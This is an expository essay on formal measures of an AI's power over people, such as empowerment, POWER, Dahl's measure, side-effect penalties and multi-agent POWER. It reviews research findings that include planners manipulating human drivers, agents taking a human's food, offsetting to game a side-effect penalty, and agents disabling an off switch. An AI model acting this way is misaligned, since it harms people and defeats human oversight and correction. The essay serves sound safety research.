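The AI's effect on the person, F_HA, does not appear in this formula but in the person's, where it lowers their empowerment. Under this definition, an AI gains no empowerment by throwing a person's life into disorder, and the damage shows only if someone also computes the person's empowerment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could in principle quantify influence over others, but leave this for future work. The obvious way to do it would be to give the AI a sensor for the person's state, so that F_HA carried the signal. That would capture physical coupling, but it would capture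 persuasion only if the dynamics already included how the person reacts, because the blocks describe what happens when the other agents take no actions of their own.

With larger blocks, an agent also has to decide how to spread its limited effort over different actions, and the best spread depends on the interference from everyone else. The agents take turns finding their best spread while the others' stay fixed, and repeat this until nobody can do better alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Unlike a frozen policy, this lets the others adjust. But when an agent picks a real action, it assumes all the others do nothing and chooses the action that leads to the highest empowerment.

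### Pendulums and flocks

Shah and colleagues first tested this on two pendulums whose tips are linked by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque at its own hinge and senses its own angle. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there while holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Domination is a by-product of an agent securing control over its own angle, and the objective does not reward it directly.

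In a second version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent then got upright over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone. Its sensor still covered only its own angle, so its measured empowerment looks like power over itself, but it had that power only because of its partner's behaviour. Changing the sensor would not reveal this dependence, but cutting off the partner's behaviour, as in the second step of the procedure above, would.

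The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed in two dimensions. Each agent's heading drifts towards its neighbours' headings, but the agent can also turn itself. When the agents only drifted, the flock converged on one direction and average empowerment fell steadily, because an agent carried along by its neighbours has little control over its heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and average empowerment stayed much higher. Shah and colleagues also ran a flock of 100 in which every other agent maximised the empowerment of one chosen leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

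In the flock, the alignment rule is part of the dynamics, so the off-diagonal blocks do include agents' reactions to each other. If one agent turns, its neighbours tend to follow. These effects are very local, and the average size of a block falls from about 10⁻⁴ for the closest pairs to about 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant. Most blocks can therefore be ignored, which reduces the computation needed for large groups. This shortcut may not work for an AI that talks to thousands of people in different places, where physical distance is a poor guide to influence.

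### Rewarding influence on other people's actions

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the direct route and rewarded agents for changing what others do. They describe the result as a social form of empowerment. At each step, an agent considers other actions it could have taken and works out how another agent would have responded to each. Averaging those responses gives the other agent's behaviour if it took no account of the first. The reward is the distance between that average and the response to the action actually taken:

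influence = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

Here a_k is the influencer's action, a_j is the other agent's action, s_j is what the other agent can observe, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

If the AI in the flat asks half the time and q is 0.5, the person moves in a quarter of all steps. A request raises the chance of moving from a quarter to a half, which scores 0.21 bits. Silence lowers it from a quarter to zero, which scores 0.42 bits. The average is 0.31 bits, close to the 0.32 that the person-only sensor gave, and the lamp contributes nothing. The two figures differ because empowerment uses the best mix of requests and silence, while Jaques and colleagues use the mix the agent actually chooses. An AI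 that could get people to move but never asked would score zero on their measure and keep its full empowerment.

Jaques and colleagues trained agents in two games where individuals do well by grabbing apples but the group does better if they cooperate. In both games, groups that included agents with the influence reward collected more in total than groups of ordinary learning agents, and more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence. In one game, *Cleanup*, a single influencer learned to move only when going after an apple. The other agents came to treat its movement as a sign that there were apples they couldn't see, and its stillness as a sign that there were none. Much of its influence therefore came from doing nothing, as it does for the AI in the flat.

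The quantity does not distinguish helping from exploiting. Jaques and colleagues say that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on how heavily influence counts in the reward. They argue that influence through messages avoids this problem, because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. That argument depends on the listener having had time to learn which messages are worth heeding, and a person who gets a misleading request for the first time hasn't had that time.

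Shah and colleagues contrast their agents, which seek control over their own future states, with those of Jaques and colleagues, which seek to affect others regardless of who benefits. The second goal is closer to what a modeller wants when measuring an AI's power over people, but it requires a model of the person as someone who acts. The induced transition function alone is not enough, because it averages over the person's actions.

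### Drivers as part of the dynamics

A planner can also exploit people's reactions without any reward for influence. An early demonstration came from self-driving cars. Planners at the time typically predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, which amounts to cutting off the reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the reaction back. They first learned a reward function for human drivers from demonstrations in a simulator, with weights on features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars. For each plan u_R that the car might follow, their method computes the driver's best response u_H* and then chooses

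u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the current state and R_R is the car's reward. The driver's response becomes part of the dynamics, and the car plans as a single agent that controls its own steering directly and the other car indirectly. The model assumes that the driver can anticipate the car's plan over a short horizon and simply does their best given that plan.

In simulation, the car merged in front of people to make them brake, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up at an intersection so they would go first. In some cases the researchers had rewarded the car for its effect on the driver, but it also cut in front of people when its only aim was to reach its goal sooner. A POWER calculation on this model would include every goal the car serves best by making someone yield.

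Ten licensed drivers then tried the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the car planned to slow them down (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < .0001), moved left or right as planned, and crossed the intersection first more often when the plan was for them to do so. Their responses went in the direction the model predicted but did not match it exactly. The study was small and done in a simulator, but it shows that a rough model of people can be good enough to influence what they do.

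The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that the car is more efficient when it uses the responsive model than when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle. The second step of the procedure makes the same comparison, but with a power measure instead of travel efficiency. The car could also probe drivers, for example by edging into a lane to find out whether someone was paying attention.

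Probing adds to an AI's power because the AI can use its influence better when it knows how the person will respond. Suppose the person in the flat agrees to everything on half of all days and nothing on the other half. An AI that cannot tell which kind of day it is has 1.32 bits of power, the same as at q = 0.5. An AI that can tell has 2 bits on good days and 1 on bad days, an average of 1.5. The extra 0.18 bits come from information about the person, who behaves the same way in both cases.

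Later work extended the idea and raised doubts about it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners using game theory were making cars more aggressive, and proposed building courtesy into their objectives. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presented influencing people, including their choice of route, as a way to make traffic safer and less congested. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go, because if it only watched, it would wrongly conclude that a fast driver wanted to go no faster than the car ahead. It then slows down and blocks fast drivers until they change lanes.

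*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) states that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. To keep the computation manageable, each car in its model accounts for its influence on one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. If that driver brakes and the cars behind have to brake too, the calculation leaves out those further reactions. A power figure computed from such a model would include only the part of the car's power that runs through the first driver.

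## Whether power over people appears only as reachable states

Suppose a trolley replaces the person in the flat. When the AI tells it to change rooms, it does so with probability q, and it never moves without a command. The four joint states now describe the lamp and the trolley, and the AI has the same four actions. The transition probabilities are unchanged, so POWER and empowerment are unchanged too. We therefore can't tell from either measure whether the AI can move a person or a machine.

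### Why the figures must agree

The argument works for any two worlds whose states and actions can be paired off so that matching actions in matching states lead to matching results with equal probability.

- **Reachability.** The probability of a path is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities along it. Every policy in one world therefore has a counterpart in the other that produces matching paths equally often.
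- **POWER.** Turner and colleagues write their definition in terms of visit distributions, which list the expected discounted number of visits that a policy makes to each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives the policy's value. Both worlds offer the same visit distributions, so the best value under any reward function is the same in both. The averages agree as well if the modeller uses the same γ and draws matching rewards.
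- **Empowerment.** The formula contains only the probabilities p(y | a). These are the same in both worlds if the sensors read matching parts of the state, so the channels have the same capacity.

Any other measure computed from only these ingredients must also give the two flats the same value. In the terms of *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the flats are a definitional identity, meaning one model under two names. They differ only before folding, when the person's flat is a stochastic game with two agents and the trolley's is an MDP with one. Folding turns both into the same MDP, and no later calculation can recover which flat that MDP came from. This limit also applies to formal tests for whether something is an agent, if they use only the induced transition function.

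The argument also applies outside reinforcement learning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from the worry that AI agents will pursue power over humanity, then defines power using decision trees. The agent decides at choice nodes, while each branch at a chance node has a fixed probability. The agent's strategies give it a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and more. By this definition, an AI in the flat has more power with a person who always agrees than with one who agrees half the time. But the tree represents the person's answer as a chance node, and it would represent the trolley's motor with the same node.

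Another of Tarsney's definitions doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent can bring about, so swapping the outcomes' labels leaves the measured power unchanged. He wants to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals, and favouring particular outcomes would be a mistake for that purpose. POWER has the same symmetry when the rewards of all states are independent and identically distributed, and so does empowerment when the sensor reads the whole state. These measures therefore can't distinguish people from objects, even within one flat. An AI that can only switch the lamp has the same POWER and empowerment as one that can only move a fully compliant person, because swapping the labels turns one AI's lotteries into the other's.

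People are more complicated than trolleys, and a more detailed model would separate this person from this trolley. The person who stops agreeing after a dark arrival needs a bit of memory that the simple trolley lacks. But a trolley with a light sensor that locks its wheels after a dark arrival has the same states and transition probabilities as that person, so the AI's POWER falls by the same amount in both flats. Extra detail can change the figure, but some machine will always give the same figure. This matching fails for someone who responds to the AI's policy as a whole, but then there is no exact folded model from which to compute the measures.

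### What survives folding

It would be wrong to conclude that folding removes every trace of power over people. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not do otherwise. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would do so anyway. A police officer who diverts traffic that would have gone straight ahead does have power. Dahl measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

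M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98.

In the flat, w is asking the person to change rooms and x is the person changing rooms. The probability of x is q with w and 0 without it, so M = q − 0 = q. The induced transition function contains both probabilities, so this minimal kind of power over a person still appears when we treat the person as part of the environment.

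The next table compares M with the capacity of the channel from A's choice whether to act to B's response. The example of the President also comes from Dahl and uses invented probabilities that the Senate will raise taxes with and without a televised appeal from the President.

| Case | Chance of response if A acts | Chance otherwise | M | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who always agrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
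| Jones, under threat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Person who agrees half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| President's appeal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Person who moves at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who does the opposite | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both measures are zero exactly when the response is statistically independent of what A does. They differ in the last row, which shows what Dahl calls negative power. His example is a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn. M is negative even though the father wanted the boy to stay, because M does not depend on intent. Empowerment does not distinguish negative power from positive power. An AI that has worked out that a person does the opposite of what it asks can get them to move by staying silent and keep them in place by asking them to move, so it has as much control as it would over someone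 obedient.

The trolley argument also applies to M, because the same subtraction gives q for the trolley. Dahl avoids calling that power by stipulating that power is a relation among people, though he admits that ordinary speech also applies the word to objects. His measure works for the flat because the modeller knows that "second room" records something the person did. If the AI drove the person's wheelchair, the subtraction would give 1 even though the person had done nothing. A modeller using Dahl's measure therefore has to mark which variables record a person's acts, and a change in someone's location does not always count as one.

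Dahl also doubted that anyone could put different kinds of power on one scale. He could get each of ten students to attend a Friday examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which had more power unless they were prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable. POWER and empowerment do give a single scale, but only after the modeller decides how finely to divide people's behaviour into states. If the AI can direct a person to any of four chairs, it has 2 bits of empowerment in a model that records the chair and 1 bit in a model that records only the side of the room.

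Max Weber's older definition of power, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes beside Dahl's, refers to people realising their will even against resistance. This definition cannot be expressed once other people are folded into the environment, because q does not record whether anyone resisted.

### Putting people into the state or the rewards

One reply to the trolley argument is that the state left out too much. If power over people matters, the modeller can add people's beliefs, preferences or consent to the state, and the measure will then include the AI's ability to change them.

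Suppose the AI can either ask the person to go into the other room or push them there, and both always work. If the state records only the lamp and the room, pushing has the same effect as asking, so POWER is 4/5 and one-step empowerment is 2 bits whether or not the AI can push. Now add a bit that records whether the person agreed to their last move, and start in a state where they did. A patient AI that can ask and push can reach and hold all eight states, so its POWER is 8/9. It can produce six of them in one step, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. An AI that can only ask stays at 4/5 and 2 bits. The two AIs differ only in the ability to move someone without their agreement, which the original model left out.

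The trolley can also have an extra bit, recording whether it last moved under its own motor or because the AI pushed it. The figures are again 8/9 and 2.58 bits. They concern consent in one flat and a motor in the other only because the modeller gave the bits different names. The modeller also has to judge when to set the consent bit. Jones reads the book because he would otherwise fail the course, and the transition probabilities don't determine whether he agreed to read it.

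Given such labels, a measure can be informative about people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one simulated person, the user, in a space shared with another, the bystander. The state includes people's goals as well as their situations, and the model specifies from the start who is the user and who is the bystander. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than under a reference policy for the assistant. Empowerment is averaged over an episode because the assistant affects which situations come up. This comparison can reveal harm that the assistant's own empowerment would not show, but only if someone has modeled the bystander as an agent with actions of their own.

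The other reply leaves the state as it is and chooses reward functions that mention people. If every reward depends only on which room the person is in, a patient AI has a POWER of 2/3 when q is above zero and 1/2 when q is zero. The difference of 1/6 comes entirely from the AI's ability to move the person, and the lamp no longer matters. But to write such reward functions, the modeller must already know which states differ in something about a person. Rewards that depend only on the trolley's room would give the same two values.

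Both replies are good advice for anyone modeling a particular situation. Needing labels as an input does not make a measure defective, just as nobody expects a scale to identify what is on it. The problem is reporting the figure without the labels, or using a measure in the hope of not needing any.

### Penalties for side effects

Research on side effects provides a practical case. A side effect is an unnecessary disruption that an agent causes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase as it carries a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage side effects without listing them in advance or defining them through particular features of the state. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's task reward, equal to a constant β times the following quantity:

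d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and |S| is the number of states. Reach(s, x) is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for reaching x, where N is the number of steps it takes. Reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across states relative to the baseline, with gains counted as zero.

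The choice of baseline matters when someone else is present. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't change how long that takes. Once the human has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent therefore removed the dish. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 was the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues trace the fault to irreversible changes that the agent does not cause, and they list "the forces of nature" and "the actions of other agents" together when describing these changes.

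Another of their tests has almost the same layout. A belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off the belt. The agent did well in this test when the baseline was the starting state. In both tests, something irreversible is about to happen to an object on a belt, and whether the agent should intervene depends on whether someone is about to eat the object or it is about to break by accident. The designers put this difference into the task reward and into a separate performance score that the agent never saw, but not into the penalty.

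### Correcting the baseline

The 2018 correction changed the baseline. It defined s′ as the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start. The human eats the dish in that baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. Agents with this baseline behaved almost perfectly in the restaurant. But in the vase test, some of them took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, which returned the world to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues called this offsetting. They avoided it by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and simulated what would follow to catch delayed effects.

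In a further test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode. When penalties were measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, because staying on preserved their options. Agents penalized for any change in their options did not disable it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a reward for still being able to do other tasks later. Each possible future task is to reach some state, and the reward is proportional to the best value the agent could obtain on each task, averaged over all tasks. This is close to POWER, and it gives the agent a reason to take food away from a human, since no one can use eaten food in a future task.

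They demonstrated the incentive in a world with two states. The agent starts in x₀ and can stay there, but the default action leads to x₁, from which it cannot return. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task will be to reach x₀ or x₁, the agent does better by preventing the default whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

At γ = 0.99, the agent would have a reason to interfere unless the task of reaching x₁ were at least a hundred times as likely as the task of reaching x₀. The model applies equally whether x₁ stands for an eaten meal or a broken vase.

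Their solution is to imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same future task. The real agent is rewarded only when both have finished, so in a deterministic world the value of a task is the smaller of the two agents' values. Saving the dish no longer helps, because in the second agent's world the human has already eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy. In the restaurant test, the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. Adding the baseline did not change how many side effects the agents caused in the other tests.

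The corrected agent leaves the dish alone because the dish would have gone anyway, and it would do the same if the belt emptied into a bin. It can therefore avoid interfering with what a person does without representing them as a person. But the correction protects only what would have happened by default, and it does not distinguish between changes the agent makes to people and changes it makes to things.

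Suppose the AI in the flat can either switch the lamp or ask a fully compliant person to leave the room. Under the 2018 penalty with the one-step baseline and γ = 0.99, both actions incur the same penalty of 0.01/4 = 0.0025, because the only state that becomes harder to reach is the one the AI has just left, whose reachability drops from 1 to 0.99. If the person agrees only half the time, the penalty for a successful request rises to 0.0074, because the AI would need longer to get them back. A trolley with an unreliable motor would incur the same penalty for the same reason.

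Penalising a fall in empowerment would not solve this. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent's empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If the agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its empowerment might not fall, so it would not be penalised for the vase that broke as a result.

The 2020 paper also reversed the earlier advice about baselines. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The one-step comparison penalises the agent for opening the door, which it has to do anyway. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing from the start, and relying on the task reward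 to prevent offsetting. A passer-by who came in through the open door and knocked over the vase would count the same as the wind in this calculation.

Their proof does not cover worlds with chance events. They illustrate the difficulty with a human who walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the human alone when the human is going to knock over the vase, and to avoid breaking it the other nine times. Comparing the agent with an average of the two cases would not achieve this. They suggest comparing it with one particular run of the world, by fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A designer could not do it for a real person, whose behaviour has no seed to fix.

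## Strategic response: recomputing the measure when people adapt

If a model represents people with a fixed policy or random seed, they cannot change what they do after seeing how an AI behaves. Game theory has several methods for working out where such changes lead, and a modeller can recompute the AI's power with each.

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent makes a commitment when it fixes its policy first and lets the others see it before they choose. Its commitment value is the most it can get this way. The person in the flat who moved only if the AI's policy would leave the lamp on was responding to a commitment, and this lowered a patient AI's POWER. In other situations, taking the person's response into account raises POWER.

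### A game of Chicken

Suppose an AI and a person are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the person's second.

| | Person swerves | Person goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| AI swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| AI goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the modeller assumes the person always swerves, the AI does best by going straight and gets 3. If the modeller assumes the person always goes straight, the AI does best by swerving and gets 1. Against a person who swerves with probability p, the AI's expected payoff is 3p from going straight and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from swerving. Both equal 1.5 when p is 1/2.

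The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, so the AI gets 3 or 1. In the third, each driver swerves half the time, so they crash one time in four and each gets 1.5 on average. The AI's commitment value is 3, because if the person sees it lock its steering wheel to go straight, they must choose between 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing.

A frozen model of a person can therefore set the AI's value too low or too high. Suppose the modeller has only watched the person drive among cautious cars that always swerve. The person has learned to go straight, so the model gives the AI a value of 1, although an AI that made it obvious it would not swerve could get 3. Now suppose the person has only met cars that never swerve, and has learned to swerve every time. The model gives the AI a value of 3, but if the person finds out that the AI will always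 swerve to avoid a collision, they can go straight, and the AI gets only 1.

In this game, we cannot catch these errors by checking whether the frozen policy still suits the person once the AI has optimised against it, because both frozen policies pass. Swerving is the person's best response to an AI that goes straight, and going straight is their best response to an AI that swerves. Each frozen policy belongs to an equilibrium, so we cannot use the check to choose between 3 and 1.

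### Averaging over goals

POWER averages such values over many goals, so a single frozen policy has to represent the person's behaviour for all of them. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have either of two goals. The first gives it the payoffs above. The second is to let the person through, which gives it 3 if only the person goes straight, 2 if both swerve, 1 if only the AI goes straight and 0 if they crash. The person's payoffs stay the same.

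| Model of the person | AI in a hurry | AI letting the person through | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always swerves | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Frozen, always goes straight | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Responds to the AI's commitment | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An AI that wants to let the person through can commit to swerving, and the person will then go straight, while an AI in a hurry can commit to going straight, and the person will swerve. No frozen policy produces both responses, so both frozen averages are too low for an AI that can commit.

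Using equilibrium values instead does not give a single answer. If the person knows the AI's goal, the second goal has only one equilibrium, which is worth 3 to the AI. The first goal has the three equilibria described above, so the average is 3, 2.25 or 2, depending on which one the modeller picks.

People who adapt by trial and error may not reach a Nash equilibrium. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a Nash equilibrium is a good test of whether a set of policies is consistent but a poor guide to where learning will end up. Many learning rules guarantee only that, in the long run, the learner does about as well as it would have done with the best single action. If both drivers learn this way, their behaviour can become correlated. They might take turns going straight, as if obeying a traffic light, which gives each of them 2 on average. The patterns that such learning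 permits in this game can give the AI an average anywhere from 1 to 3.

### What commitment is worth

Commitment helps in many games besides Chicken. Garrido-Merchán cites a result that in two-player games, an agent that can commit to a policy, including a randomized one, can get at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both players choose at once. The result assumes that the other player, when indifferent, chooses what is best for the committed agent.

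Garrido-Merchán's example has a leader, who commits, and a follower, who responds. With its first action, the leader gets 2 if the follower takes their first action and 4 if they take their second. With its second action, the leader gets 1 or 3, respectively. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. Without commitment, the leader always prefers its first action, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to choosing by a coin toss, the follower is indifferent between their actions, and the leader gets 3.5 on average when the follower takes their second. Garrido-Merchán says that a leader restricted to deterministic policies would gain nothing from commitment, but this is a slip, because a leader that commits to its second action gets 3.

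An AI gains from committing to a policy only if the people it deals with can find out what the policy is. To use the commitment value as a measure of power, a modeller therefore has to specify what people can learn about the AI's policy, which is not part of the induced transition function.

### POWER for several players

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, proposed a definition of POWER for games with any number of players. In their model, each player first receives a type, which determines their goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. The players then act at the same time, and each player's reward depends on their own type and on everybody's actions. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. A strategy says what a player does for each type they might have, possibly at random, and a strategy profile σ contains one strategy for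 each player. The POWER of player i is then

POWER_i(σ) = E_t [ max_a E( r_i | t, a, σ_others ) ]

Here t is the player's type, a is an action, r_i is the player's reward, and σ_others contains the other players' strategies. For each goal the player might have, the modeller finds the highest average reward the player can get against those strategies, then averages the results over goals.

Stavrianos and Turner illustrate this with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage everything you do. Teammates usually fall somewhere in between because they have their own goals, and Stavrianos and Turner use Nash equilibrium to represent this.

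The definition still calculates each player's POWER, whether the AI's or the person's, by holding the other player's strategy fixed. The two figures may therefore describe outcomes that cannot both happen. If both drivers in the game of Chicken are swerving, each has a POWER of 3, because each would get 3 by going straight while the other swerved. The figures add up to 6, but the drivers never get more than 4 between them.

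### Why POWER adds up to at least the constant

Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it adds up to exactly c only when the strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. A player's POWER is the best average reward they could get against the others' strategies. It is therefore at least as large as the average reward they get from their own strategy.
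2. Adding this up over all the players, total POWER is at least the total of their average rewards.
3. In a constant-sum game, that total is c.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the AI and a person each show one side of a coin. The AI wins 1 if the sides match, and the person wins 1 if they differ, so c is 1.

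| AI shows heads | Person shows heads | AI's POWER | Person's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

The first row is the game's only equilibrium. In the second, the AI could win 80% of the time by always showing heads, but it is tossing a fair coin and wins only half the time. The extra 0.3 in the total is the reward the AI is missing. In the third row, the AI always shows heads, so the person could win every time by showing tails.

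Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because each player loses the chance to profit from the others' mistakes. In the third row, however, the AI improves its results from 50% to 80% and total POWER rises. Their conclusion holds if "improving" means becoming harder to exploit, but a player can also do better against a particular opponent while becoming easier to exploit.

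In a two-player constant-sum game, freezing the person's strategy can overstate the AI's power relative to equilibrium but never understate it, because the AI's best average reward against any fixed strategy is at least its equilibrium value. Chicken is not constant-sum, since a crash gives the drivers a total of 0 and every other outcome gives them a total of 4, which is why the error there could go either way.

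Most dealings between people and AI systems are not constant-sum either, and the theory is less complete for them. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up to the same project, places constant-sum games at one end of a scale and games where all players get the same reward at the other. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that in same-reward games the players' POWER would add up to the highest total possible, but this cannot be true of every strategy profile. In Garrido-Merchán's shared-payoff game, the best outcome is worth 10, but both agents choosing the safer third action is also an equilibrium. Each agent then has a POWER of 4, because neither can reach the better outcome alone.

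### What the fixed profile leaves out

In the discussion under Stavrianos and Turner's post, the commenter adamShimi pointed out a drawback of the definition. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everybody else's best efforts, which does not require predicting what the others will actually do. The published definition does require this, and adamShimi said it "creates a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies". He accepted that looking at Nash equilibria deals with part of the problem. However, as the Chicken example shows, a modeller may still have to choose among several equilibria.

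Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that total POWER in a constant-sum game is greater the worse everyone plays, which could suggest that people would be better off if they were all less competent. He proposed a separate notion, "useful power", meaning a player's share of a fixed total. Turner replied that a player who faces weak opponents really has more opportunities, and that forcing the figures to add up to a constant would hide this. Turner's version has an advantage for someone assessing an AI, because the AI's POWER will reflect any human habits it could exploit, even if it has not yet exploited them.

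Turner also said that the definition does not cover the power of moving first. His example was the game of Chicken, in which one driver can bully the other into swerving if the other is convinced that he will tear off his steering wheel. Turner called this an intriguing problem but set it aside because he and Stavrianos wanted to study competition over resources.

The gap comes from holding the other players fixed. When the other driver's strategy is fixed, removing one of the AI's actions can never increase the most it can get, so tearing off the steering wheel cannot increase its POWER. If the other driver can respond, the same act can raise the AI's value from 1.5 to 3. The original, single-agent POWER has the same limitation. So does empowerment, because removing actions can never let the AI send more information through a fixed channel.

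A reader raised a similar question in 2022, when Harris introduced a series of experiments on POWER. The reader described a used-car sale in which both sides would accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept, so the buyer has become more powerful by giving up options. Harris replied that an agent loses something by giving up its own options but, depending on the situation, may gain more by limiting someone else's.

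Turner later added a different caution to his website's copy of the 2021 post. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards shape an AI during training but don't necessarily become what it pursues. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to anyone who reads POWER as an average over the goals a trained AI might have.

### Freezing the human before the AI learns

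Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, applied POWER to a human and an AI that act over many steps. Their method freezes the human deliberately:

1. Draw two reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI.
2. Let the human find the best policy for their reward function while the AI moves at random. This stands for a world in which nobody has yet built a capable AI.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI find its own best policy against it.
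4. Work out how well each of them does from every state when they follow these two policies.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results, with the same subtraction and rescaling as in the original definition of POWER.

The AI's figure is the ordinary POWER of an agent in a folded model, averaged over many possible people. The human's figure differs because POWER normally measures the best an agent could do, but here the human keeps a policy they learned before the AI could act effectively. A low figure may mean that the AI has taken away the human's options, or that the human still has good options but has not adjusted to use them. If the human's POWER were instead calculated from their best response to the AI's new policy, as in Stavrianos and Turner's definition, it would be the same or higher.

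Chicken shows how sensitive the method can be to small changes in the person's payoffs. If the AI chooses at random, swerving and going straight are each worth 1.5 to the person. Harris and Suo split ties evenly, so the person swerves half the time and the AI's value is 1.5. If the person minded crashing slightly more, they would always swerve and the AI's value would be 3, but if they minded it slightly less, they would always go straight and the AI's value would be 1. Averaging over many goals smooths out such jumps, but the result still depends on how the AI behaves while the person is learning. Harris and Suo say this choice can have a significant effect and leave it for others to explore. Harris has since announced the release of POWERplay, the software they used to estimate POWER.

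### The grid experiments

Their first two-agent experiments used a three-by-three grid. Each agent could be in any cell, including the one the other agent was in, so there were 81 joint states. The agents could not block or push each other. The reward for each joint state was a random number between 0 and 1.

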